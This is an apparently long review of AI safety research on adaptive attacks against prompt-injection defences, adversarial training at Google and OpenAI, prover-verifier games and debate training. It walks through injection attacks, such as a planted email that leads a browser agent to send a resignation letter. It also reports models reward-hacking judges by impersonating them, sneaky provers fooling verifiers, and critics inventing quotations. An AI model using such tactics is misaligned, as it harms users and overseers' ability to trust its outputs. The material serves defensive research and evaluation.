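In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, whether these relied on carefully worded instructions, extra training, separate filters or checks hidden from the attacker. The most resistant filter still let through 71% of attacks.

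Three of the defences involved training a model on examples of attacks. The attack success rate against one of them, Meta SecAlign, was 2% on a fixed benchmark but 96% with an adaptive attacker. The rate against another, Circuit Breakers, reached 100% on HarmBench.

These are worst-case rates, because the attackers had large computing budgets and the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence. The rates don't predict how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, but a company whose model can read private email has to plan for sophisticated ones.

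The three trained defences had learned from attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues note that in image recognition, training has given meaningful robustness only when the program searches for new attacks throughout training, and only against the kinds of attack it searches for. This offers some support for self-play, though attacks are much easier to define and search for in image recognition than in language models.

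Another of the twelve defences, Data Sentinel, is a detector for prompt injections. It was trained with a minimax objective, meaning that it minimised its losses against the most damaging attacks its training could find. The adaptive attackers got past it in every case. A game-theoretic objective therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, because a minimax solution protects against the attacks that the training procedure can search, and a different search can find others.

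Human attackers did better still. The researchers ran a competition with more than 500 entrants, who collectively beat every defence on a selected set of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. Humans may since have lost that advantage. OpenAI reports in *GPT-Red* that its trained attacker from July 2026 found working injections against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers did so in 13%. The two comparisons used different people and targets, and OpenAI ran the second on its own copy of a published test.

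### Google: training Gemini on successful injections

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injections that aim to steal private data. Automated attackers produced a few successful injections, and a model expanded these into thousands, set in invented conversations that contained details such as passport numbers. For each injection, the team generated a reply that ignored it and did what the user had asked. The team first trained Gemini to imitate these replies, then used reinforcement learning to train it on further attacks.

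Shi and colleagues tested the trained model with three automated attackers on email tools, which had appeared in the training data, and calendar tools, which hadn't. Averaged over the six combinations, the attack success rate fell from 89% for Gemini 2.0 to 42% for Gemini 2.5. They call this a reduction of about 47%, but it is 47 percentage points, or a little over half. The drop varied widely between attackers. With the calendar tools, one attacker's success rate fell from 98.6% to zero, while another's fell only from 100% to 94.6%. The two models also differ in more than this training, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

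The model looked much more robust on an easier test. On 1,799 prompts with injections written against Gemini 2.0, the attacks' success rate fell from 92% to 18%, even though the prompts used five tools absent from the training data. The model's resistance carried over to new tools much better than to new attacks. Shi and colleagues say that without adaptive tests they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness.

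A warning in the prompt not to reveal private information protected that information better than the training did. Against the strongest attacker in the calendar setting, the warning held the attacker's success rate to 10.8% with Gemini 2.0. Combining it with training lowered the rate to 6.2%. The warning has a drawback, because users sometimes want a model to share private details with someone they trust. Shi and colleagues say training won't make the model immune, and they recommend protection at every layer of the system.

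### OpenAI: an attacker that learns

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to target the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser, which can click, type and send messages for the user. The attacker can test an attack in a simulation and read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see, before settling on it. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and an email planted in the inbox led the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter.

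OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that currently beat it, and has already released one version trained this way. It published no success rates for attacks before or after the training, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, will probably never be fully "solved".

Its successor, GPT-Red, is an attacker that OpenAI trained at the same time as a varied set of defenders. GPT-Red earned reward for causing a genuine failure, and the defenders earned reward for resisting while still finishing their original task. OpenAI then used the trained attacker to write injections for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, and that its ordinary abilities didn't suffer.

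That figure measures the model against the same attacker that helped train it. On Gray Swan's benchmark of hidden instructions, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5, according to results reproduced in Schneier on Security. OpenAI had used weaker forerunners of GPT-Red on every model since GPT-5.3, so the comparison shows what the stronger attacker added, which was almost nothing on this test. This is only one benchmark, and it covers hidden instructions, not direct ones. But it is the kind of test that is relevant to new attacks, and the large gains on OpenAI's own tests didn't carry over to it.

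OpenAI continued the same training with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. On OpenAI's internal tests with hidden instructions, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, or about eighteen times fewer failures. These tests used OpenAI's GPT-Red evaluations, so they too rely on an attacker related to the one used in training. The results are also averages over single attempts. If attempts were independent, a failure rate of 0.21% would give an attacker with 300 tries a 47% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI describes the model's own resistance to jailbreaks as one of several layers of protection, and adds classifiers and other safeguards in the product.

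### Training in rounds is not solving a game

These developers find attacks that currently work, train the model to resist them, and search again. None claims to have found a Nash equilibrium between attacker and defender. Each round can help without bringing the two sides closer to an equilibrium, because the model may lose its resistance to earlier attacks. OpenAI checks for this loss by rerunning old jailbreaks on each new model.

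GPT-Red's training looks most like a game, since the attacker and its defenders learn together with opposing rewards. But according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks only after GPT-Red had finished learning. That procedure doesn't rule out that a new attacker, trained from scratch against GPT-5.6, would do better than GPT-Red.

Adaptive tests can estimate how far a defender is from an equilibrium, where an attacker would gain nothing by switching attacks. Researchers freeze the defender, let an attacker keep improving, and measure how much the attacker gains. The gain is a lower bound on how exploitable the defender is, because the search may have missed a better attack. Against Gemini 2.5, old attacks worked 18% of the time and the best new one worked 94.6% of the time. This suggests the defender was not at an equilibrium, but the difference is only a rough guide to the gain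 because the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

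## Solutions a weaker checker can verify: prover-verifier games

A prover-verifier game trains the judge along with the model it scores, whereas the attacker-defender games keep the judge fixed. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker model, the verifier, acts as the judge and learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, which should push it towards reasoning that a weaker model, or a person with little time, can check.

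Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school maths, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer, included several approaches to each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these heavily optimised solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

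### Proofs as a game

The idea of a prover convincing a weaker checker comes from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. Suppose a prover claims that 8,051 has a divisor other than 1 and itself. Finding one by hand takes a while, but if the prover offers 83, the checker can confirm it with a single division. If the prover made the same claim about 8,053, which is prime, no number it offered would pass. The division test is complete, meaning that some prover can always convince the checker of a true claim, and sound, meaning that no prover can convince the checker of a false one.

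In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) asked whether neural networks could learn such rules by playing a game. The verifier does best by answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover, which is more powerful but untrusted, does best when the verifier answers "yes", whatever the truth. Their interests therefore conflict only when the right answer is "no".

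Whether the game teaches honest proof depends on which player commits to a strategy first. If the prover does, the verifier adapts and exploits any difference between the messages sent with true claims and those sent with false ones. The prover's loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes". If the messages lead the verifier to assign 0.9 to "yes" for true claims and 0.1 for false ones, and both kinds are equally common, the average loss is 1.20. If the messages carry no information, the verifier assigns 0.5 to "yes" and the loss is 0.69. The prover therefore does best by sending noise, a failure that Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

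If the verifier commits first to a rule like the division test, the prover can get a "yes" only with a real proof. Anil and colleagues prove that in this version the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound rules, provided the verifier commits before it sees the question. A verifier that had already seen the question could adopt the rule "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever was right, without checking anything. If both players choose at the same time, honest proof is a Nash equilibrium, but so is an outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover, which creates the same selection problem as in the Canberra game.

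The experiments used small networks and toy tasks. In one, the verifier had to identify the colour of a plus sign in a 10 × 10 image, but could look at only part of the image, and the prover told it where to look. After training, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and kept optimising the prover's messages to fool it. The verifier still rejected at least 99% of false claims, whereas one trained with an always cooperative prover accepted all of them.

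### OpenAI's training rounds

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI extended the game from yes-or-no questions to full solutions of grade-school maths problems. One prover is instructed to play either a helpful role, writing correct solutions, or a sneaky role, writing wrong ones. In both roles it should convince the verifier. The verifier is a much smaller model, with about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. It sees one solution at a time, whereas a judge in a debate also hears an opposing critic.

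Half the training problems go to the verifier and half to the prover. A round goes like this:

1. The verifier starts from its original weights and trains on right and wrong solutions to the same problems. It learns to score the right ones higher, by the Bradley–Terry formula. In the first round, all the solutions come from the untrained prover. Later rounds mix in solutions from the provers of every earlier round.
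2. The prover also starts from its original weights. The program gives it a problem and a random role, samples a batch of solutions, and reinforces those that earn the most reward.
3. The new helpful and sneaky solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round.

Only the collected solutions carry over between rounds. If a solution fools the verifier in one round, the verifier trains on it in the next, so the sneaky prover has to find a new trick.

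Let V be the verifier's score for a solution, and V′ that score minus the average for the batch. The reward is

- V′ if V′ is positive and the solution suits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky)
- −V′ if V′ is positive and the solution doesn't suit the role
- −1 if V′ is zero or negative

Suppose the prover writes the same four solutions in each role, and their scores average 1.0.

| Solution | V | V′ | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
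|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, convincing | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Wrong, convincing | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right, unconvincing | 0.4 | −0.6 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, unconvincing | 0.2 | −0.8 | −1 | −1 |

The helpful prover loses less for a convincing wrong solution than for a correct one that fails to convince. This looks perverse and departs from the theory. Kirchner and colleagues prove a version of the 2021 theorem for their game, but it requires every solution that suits the prover's role to receive a higher reward than every solution that doesn't. They also tried a reward closer to the theorem, which equals V for solutions that suit the role and −2 for the rest. In the example, the helpful prover would get 1.9 and 0.4 for its correct solutions and −2 for each wrong one.

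Training went worse with the alternative reward. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the solutions from the two roles quickly came to differ in style, so the verifier could score well by recognising the style without checking the maths. Their measurements fit this explanation. With the original reward, a very small classifier distinguished helpful from sneaky solutions almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last. With the alternative reward, the two kinds of solution stayed easy to distinguish throughout.

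A larger gap in the theorem is that its proof assumes the verifier could judge solutions perfectly, which is in doubt when the verifier is a small network. Experiments are needed to find out whether a weak verifier can learn to check a strong prover.

### How well the verifier resisted

In one test problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. A sneaky solution from round 1 has Shawna's age right but then gives 5 × 9 as 36. One from round 3 has correct arithmetic but multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes the father 75. The round 3 solution misreads the problem, so a checker who looks only at the arithmetic will miss the mistake. More generally, GPT-4 rated most parts of the later sneaky solutions as sounder, although each solution still contained a part that it rated very low.

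To measure robustness, Kirchner and colleagues froze the verifier from each round and trained new provers solely to fool it, using three different rewards. Adaptive tests like this one have exposed weaknesses in many jailbreak defences. The attacks generally took more training steps against verifiers from later rounds. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted all three attacks for 8,000 steps in every round after the first. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until round 4. However, the attackers all came from the same model family as the prover, and an attacker built on a different model or trained for longer might do better.

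Problems appeared with both very small and large verifiers. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable, and one prover answered the problem about Shawna's father with a rambling calculation in dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was good, but the verifier didn't become more robust and the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest this is because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, though they can't rule out poorly tuned settings as the cause.

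### Did the solutions become easier for people?

In the main study, 75 contractors made about 16,000 judgments, with 45 seconds for each solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Over the training rounds, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged them as well as the solutions the prover wrote before training, which were easy to read but wrong much more often. Nobody had rated clarity during training, so training the prover to score well with a small model had also made its solutions easier for people to check.

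The study left out problems on which the prover's 128 attempts were all correct or all incorrect, about a third of the total in each round. It therefore doesn't cover the hardest problems, where people would most need help.

The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot in which ten contractors had a minute to check each solution. They caught a fairly high share of the errors, but their accuracy fell over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, and tiredness alone could have caused the fall. If the training caused the fall, it also made the model better at deceiving people. Paulus and colleagues' objection to releasing a combined attacker and defender also applies here, because the two roles share weights.

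The same pilot tested a simpler scheme with no roles, in which the prover's only reward was the verifier's score. The verifier became somewhat more robust, but people's accuracy didn't change significantly. This suggests that the two roles contribute to the method's effect, though the pilot is limited evidence.

### The accuracy cost of legibility

The helpful prover wrote solutions that people could check, but OpenAI reports that its accuracy improved only half as much as it did with training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". They add that they may have overestimated it, because the prover had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text.

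These results date from 2024 and cover one set of easy problems. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) looked for a similar conflict in 12 newer open models that write out their reasoning before answering. They gave two small models progressively longer openings of a stronger model's reasoning and recorded whether the small models could reach the right answer from each one. They used about 84,000 pieces of reasoning about maths, science and logic.

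More accurate models tended to write reasoning that was slightly less useful to the small models (a correlation of −0.39). OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked eleventh out of 12 for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for usefulness, so a model can do well on both, though its reasoning was long and repetitive, which might put off a hurried human reader. The usefulness test included only reasoning that led to a correct answer, so it measures whether a weak model can follow good reasoning, which is close to completeness. It doesn't measure soundness, which requires the weak model to notice bad reasoning.

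### The decoupled game

Kirchner and colleagues had suggested letting one model solve the problem and a second write up the solution. Kim and Lee turned this into a decoupled prover-verifier game. First they train a solver for correctness alone and fix its weights. A translator then reads the solver's solution and rewrites it in a form that the verifier can check. The translator is faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. A sneaky translator argues for a wrong answer, and is given the correct answer so that it can avoid arguing for it.

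The separation required a new definition of completeness. In the 2024 paper, a complete protocol needs a prover that solves every problem correctly. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the translator's solution whenever it is correct. They prove that, if the verifier commits first, an equilibrium exists exactly when the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound. The argument from equilibrium to these properties has three steps:

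1. A perfect verifier would have zero loss, so the verifier must have zero loss at equilibrium. It therefore accepts every correct solution from the translator.
2. If the verifier gave any credit to some wrong solution, the sneaky translator would gain by switching to it. At equilibrium, no such solution exists.
3. A faithful answer always earns more than an unfaithful one, so a translator that changed the solver's answer would gain by changing it back.

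The first step, as in the 2024 theorem, assumes access to a perfect verifier. The theorem also does not guarantee that the solver is right.

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7B-chat as the solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier, both old models by 2026. The table shows the share of correct answers on 1,024 grade-school problems.

| Model | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama before training | 9.6 |
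| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0 |
| Decoupled game | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3 |

The translator gave the same answer as the solver 99.8% of the time, which explains the accuracy in the third row. Matching the solver is easy, because the translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. The ordinary game kept only about a quarter of the improvement from correctness training, compared with half in OpenAI's experiments. Kim and Lee changed several details of the original method and used much weaker models. They acknowledge that another main cause of the ordinary prover's low score could be that it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

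The decoupled game clearly preserves accuracy. It is much less certain that the game makes solutions easier to check, since Kim and Lee ran no test with people. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the faithful translations became shorter and more structured. But one of their examples suggests that shorter translations aren't always easier to check. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The untrained translator works out 3 × 42 = 126 and then adds 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator works out 126 and then gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator also works out 126, and gives that as the answer. A reader has to do the missing addition to tell which answer is right. Kim and Lee present the shorter version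 as an improvement, but it is harder to check than the original. Their measure of faithfulness can't detect this problem because it compares only final answers.

### When the solver is wrong

The trained solver gets 43% of the test problems wrong, and a faithful translator turns each of those mistakes into a tidy solution with the same wrong answer. At the theorem's equilibrium this does no harm, because the verifier rejects every wrong solution. In practice, the harm to the user depends on how often the verifier rejects these solutions, which Kim and Lee don't report.

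When the solver is wrong, the reward changes. A faithful translation that scores above its batch's average earns the negative of its normalised score, so the most convincing translations earn less than those only slightly above average. One at or below the average earns −2. But the program compares four translations at a time, and in a group of four no score can be more than about 1.73 standard deviations above the mean. An above-average translation therefore never earns less than about −1.73, so the translator still gains by being more convincing than average, even when the answer is wrong.

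A reward that reversed this would only partly help. The program can check the solver's answers during training, but the translator has no such check in use, so it could write less convincingly about wrong answers only if it had learned to recognise them.

### The need for an answer key

Both games need solutions labelled right or wrong for training. The verifier learns from these labels, which also determine whether a solution suits the prover's role. The labels cover only the final answer, so a solution in which two mistakes cancel out counts as correct.

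Once trained, the verifier doesn't need the answer key, and it would be most valuable on problems for which nobody has one. For that to work, what it learned on problems with known answers must carry over to these. Kirchner and colleagues expect that training on varied problems might achieve this, but they trained on a single dataset and didn't test the idea. Some judgments are also hard to justify in writing at all. Most people can recognise a friend's face, for instance, but few could write down reasons that a stranger could check.

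For problems without an answer key, Kirchner and colleagues suggest training the verifier on other signals, such as whether separate solutions agree. A verifier trained on agreement would learn to accept any mistake that most of the solutions share.

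## Training with a critic before a judge: debate

In debate, one model proposes an answer, another argues against it, and a judge who may know less than either picks the winner. Unlike a prover-verifier game, debate is meant for questions without an answer key, and it usually doesn't train the judge.

### The proposal and its assumption

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models through debate. Two models play a zero-sum game in which each tries to win over a judge, and reinforcement learning rewards the winner. The proposal assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

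For some questions this is clearly true. Suppose Alice claims that 1,024 receipts add up to £52,310, and the judge has time to read only one receipt. Bob disputes the total, so Alice must give a subtotal for each half. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too, and Bob picks that one. After ten splits, the dispute is about a single receipt, which the judge can read. If Alice's figures are all correct, Bob has no false claim to pick.

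Most questions don't split this neatly. A long argument can contain a mistake that neither side can locate, and a judge can be swayed by confident prose. Let J(a, c) be the probability that the judge accepts answer a after reading critique c. Against the strongest possible critic, Alice's best answer is the one that maximises

min_c J(a, c)

Debate training rewards honesty only if a correct answer, after its most damaging critique, is still more likely to convince the judge than any wrong answer is after its own. Suppose a judge without a critic accepts a correct solution 70% of the time and a persuasive wrong one 80% of the time, so training on the judge's verdicts rewards the wrong solution. If the most damaging critiques lower those rates to 60% and 25%, training rewards the correct solution instead. But if the critic can mislead the judge well enough to lower the correct solution's rate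 to 20%, training rewards the wrong solution again.

Early experiments mostly tested whether debate helps a judge, without training the debaters. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that it did when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. The advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too, so some of the advantage came from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers. They assigned each debater a side, so a debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time. This setup can show whether debate helps the judge, but not whether it teaches a model to give better answers.

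### One round between Alice and Bob

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this second question at Google DeepMind. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a language model acts as the judge. One model plays both Alice and Bob, with different instructions for each role. A round goes like this:

1. Alice reads a maths problem, reasons in private, and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
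2. Bob reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads all three texts and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. The program runs the judge eight times.
4. Alice earns r, the share of the eight votes in Alice's favour, and Bob earns 1 − r.

The two rewards always add up to 1, which makes the players' interests as opposed as in a zero-sum game.

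For example, Alice might be asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 3. There are 50 multiples of 2, 33 multiples of 3 and 16 multiples of both, so the answer is 50 + 33 − 16 = 67. In one attempt, Alice forgets the overlap and answers 83. Bob points out that she counted 6 twice, and she gets only one of the eight votes, so she earns 0.125 and Bob earns 0.875. In another attempt, Alice answers 67. Bob complains that the solution never says whether 100 is included, but Alice still gets seven votes and earns 0.875. Training makes the second solution more likely. If the judge had read the solutions without Bob's criticisms and given each six votes, both would have earned 0.75, and training would not have favored either solution.

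Each debate trains one of the two roles. To train Alice, the program samples several solutions to the same problem and follows each with one critique. To train Bob, it fixes one solution and samples several critiques of it. About half of each batch goes to each role, and the judge never changes.

In a companion post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that only Alice's first answer matters after training. Users never see Bob. They compare Bob to a highly motivated defence lawyer (though his job is closer to a prosecutor's) and accept that he may lie, as long as Alice's solutions become correct and well behaved.

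### Forty-five per cent of the gap

The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that score but soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was grading a stronger one. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that also used it for rewards.

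Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% when Alice trained without a critic, 74.7% with Bob, and 77.3% with rewards from the answer key. Debate therefore recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

of the gap. The comparison pools three runs without a critic and four with one, and there was only a single run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident, because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

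Two points would be a small return for the trouble of running a second player. What happened to the judge is more important. Kenton and colleagues measured how well its verdicts matched the answer key with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and TN is the number it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

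Suppose Alice writes 100 solutions, of which 70 are right. Early in training, the judge accepts 63 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.69. Later, Alice has learned to sound convincing, and the judge accepts 69 of the right ones and 27 of the wrong ones. The judge now accepts 96% of the solutions, up from 69%, so Alice seems to have improved greatly if we go by the reward, but Alice's accuracy hasn't changed and the MCC has fallen to 0.20. The judge's plain accuracy falls only from 87% to 72%, because a judge that accepts everything is still right about 70 of the 100 solutions.

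Without a critic, this is roughly what happened: reward kept rising, the MCC fell steadily, and accuracy peaked and then declined. With Bob, the MCC held up for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. The 72.6% is the score of a model picked at its peak using an answer key. A developer without the key couldn't see the peak, and training for longer would have produced a worse model. With debate, the exact stopping point matters much less.

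In the transcripts, the unopposed Alice fooled the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Alice also declared problems flawed, and the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. These tricks carried over easily to new problems. The gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones was much smaller with the judge than with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because a judge's weakness is much the same on every question, while a mathematical skill helps with only some.

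Debate may be less stable than it looks here, partly because of how the players were trained. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice. Alice therefore changed more slowly at each step, which could by itself explain some of the delay in reward hacking. It can't easily explain the higher peak or the absence of impersonation late in training. A run without a critic at the same slow rate would show how much of the stability comes from Bob.

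Kenton and colleagues also matched Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. Alice improved for about the first 40% of training and Bob for about the first 25%, and neither improved consistently after that. They saw no clear cycling, which the matching-pennies example suggests could happen. This is some evidence that training had settled, though not necessarily at an equilibrium.

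### A weaker judge and players told to mislead

Debate is supposed to be most useful when the judge can't solve the problem. To imitate this, Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words. The judge's MCC fell fastest without a critic, more slowly with Bob's critique, and most slowly when Alice could also write a rebuttal. Accuracy was likewise highest with the rebuttal and lowest without a critic. Training with a rebuttal under the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as ordinary debate under the normal judge. The rebuttal had shown no advantage under the normal judge, which stayed reliable without it.

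The debates were less impressive than the accuracy. Under the weakened judge, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution or claimed that she had misread the problem, and Alice replied with capital letters and accusations. For unclear reasons, the judge still relied more on the mathematics when it had read both sides.

In another experiment, Alice was prompted to give a wrong final answer, and in some runs Bob was prompted to say whatever would lead the judge to the wrong verdict. Alice obeyed at first, sometimes revealing the instruction with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". With training, accuracy recovered to about the same peak as under the normal prompts. The reward didn't depend on the prompt, and solving the problem was apparently an easier way to earn it than defending an error. When both players had hostile prompts and the judge was weakened,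 Bob kept inventing errors and the judge performed worse, but Alice's peak accuracy was about the same.

This is a mild test, as Kenton and colleagues say. Training can easily override an instruction in a prompt, and a model that had learned over a long period to deceive might behave differently. It might also learn to lose on purpose as Bob. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try their hardest to win, so they want to start training before a model would collude with itself.

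### The critic also learns to exploit the judge

In most runs, Bob was instructed to act as an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions. Bob often did so early in training but rarely conceded by the end, because Bob loses votes by agreeing with Alice. Bob behaved the same way when instructed to present the strongest case against Alice. Some of Bob's critiques identified steps that Alice had skipped, while others were quibbles about whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers.

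Without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew until Bob won almost every round, because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. Accuracy then collapsed. If Bob wins regardless of what Alice writes, right and wrong solutions both earn 0, so Alice has nothing to learn from. Kenton and colleagues therefore penalised critiques in proportion to how far they exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. All three limits kept training stable, although at 150 words Bob grew more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

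They think that debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge by default unless rules restrict the players. That is a serious qualification, because a word limit also stops Bob from explaining a subtle error that needs 300 words. Someone also has to choose the limit. An answer key shows whether the choice worked for maths problems, but there is no such key for the questions on which people want to use debate. Bob also has the advantage of seeing Alice's solution before attacking it, while Alice must write a solution that will stand up to any attack.

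A separate experiment suggests that the judge limits what an honest critic could achieve. Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained Bob with the answer key. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict.

Debate also needs more training steps to reach its peak performance. As in Self-RedTeam, one model plays both roles, which saves memory, but training for one role may interfere with training for the other.

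### Must the critic learn?

Kenton and colleagues tried simpler ways of protecting the judge, but none worked. Asking it to pick the better of two solutions led to faster hacking than asking it to score them one at a time. Comparing pairs had helped a great deal in AdvGame, so the benefit depends on the task. Making Alice write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and didn't prevent hacking. Debates with a frozen critic, or with draws allowed, did about as well as having no critic, or worse. Kenton and colleagues conclude that Bob has to learn alongside Alice.

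The research group Arcadia Alignment reached a different result in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), using an inexpensive substitute for training. For each question, the program samples 50 solutions from Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which is more than 52,000 texts and costs about $500. A weaker model scores every exchange. The program then "trains" Alice by picking the highest-scoring of n solutions, and Bob by picking the most damaging of m critiques.

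On programming problems, picking solutions by the judge's score alone made Alice win more often, even though she was correct less often. Adding a critic removed this effect. Any extra benefit from choosing a critic for its effectiveness, rather than using an ordinary one, was within the margin of error.

The experiment covered only 28 questions and couldn't detect small gains. It also used selection rather than reinforcement learning, which seems to have done the damage at DeepMind. Selection can only choose among texts that the untrained model already writes. With reinforcement learning, the model can discover a trick, such as impersonating the judge, and learn to use it on every problem. An untrained critic may be enough until Alice starts to invent such tricks. But DeepMind's trials with frozen critics were preliminary, so it is still uncertain whether the critic needs training.

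### Rising accuracy, failing judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, and their critic did exploit the judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the experiment also used mathematics problems, a weaker judge, a run without a critic and a run with the answer key. Alice's accuracy rose during training, but Bob learned to make spurious criticisms that the judge believed.

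Alice's accuracy can rise even while the judge gets worse, because she learns from differences in reward. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones, but only 20% and 5% after Bob has learned to bluff. A right solution still gets a higher average reward than a wrong one, 0.20 compared with 0.05, so training continues to favour right solutions, though with a weaker signal. If Bob's bluffs made the judge reject right solutions as often as wrong ones, training would no longer favour right solutions.

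The two teams used tasks of different difficulty. Wells and colleagues used MATH, an older set of competition problems, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that could already solve most of them and recognise most mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which left it room to improve. Some of the improvement may then have come from learning to fit known methods into fewer tokens, which even a poor judge could reward. When most solutions are right, a critic also has fewer real mistakes to point out, but one rewarded only for rejections still has to find something to say. DeepMind's problems were hard enough for its model to make real mistakes, and its word limits limited bluffing. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most.

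### When untrained critiques help

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines, without any training, when a critique improves a judge's verdicts. The critic may agree with the proposed answer. The paper compares this setup with consultancy, in which the model that proposed the answer argues for it and no one replies.

They measured verdicts by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 for "correct" verdicts, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), and the F1 for "incorrect" verdicts, 2TN/(2TN + FP + FN). A judge therefore can't score well by approving everything. The early judge in the example with 100 solutions scores 0.85, and the later one, which accepts almost everything, scores 0.50.

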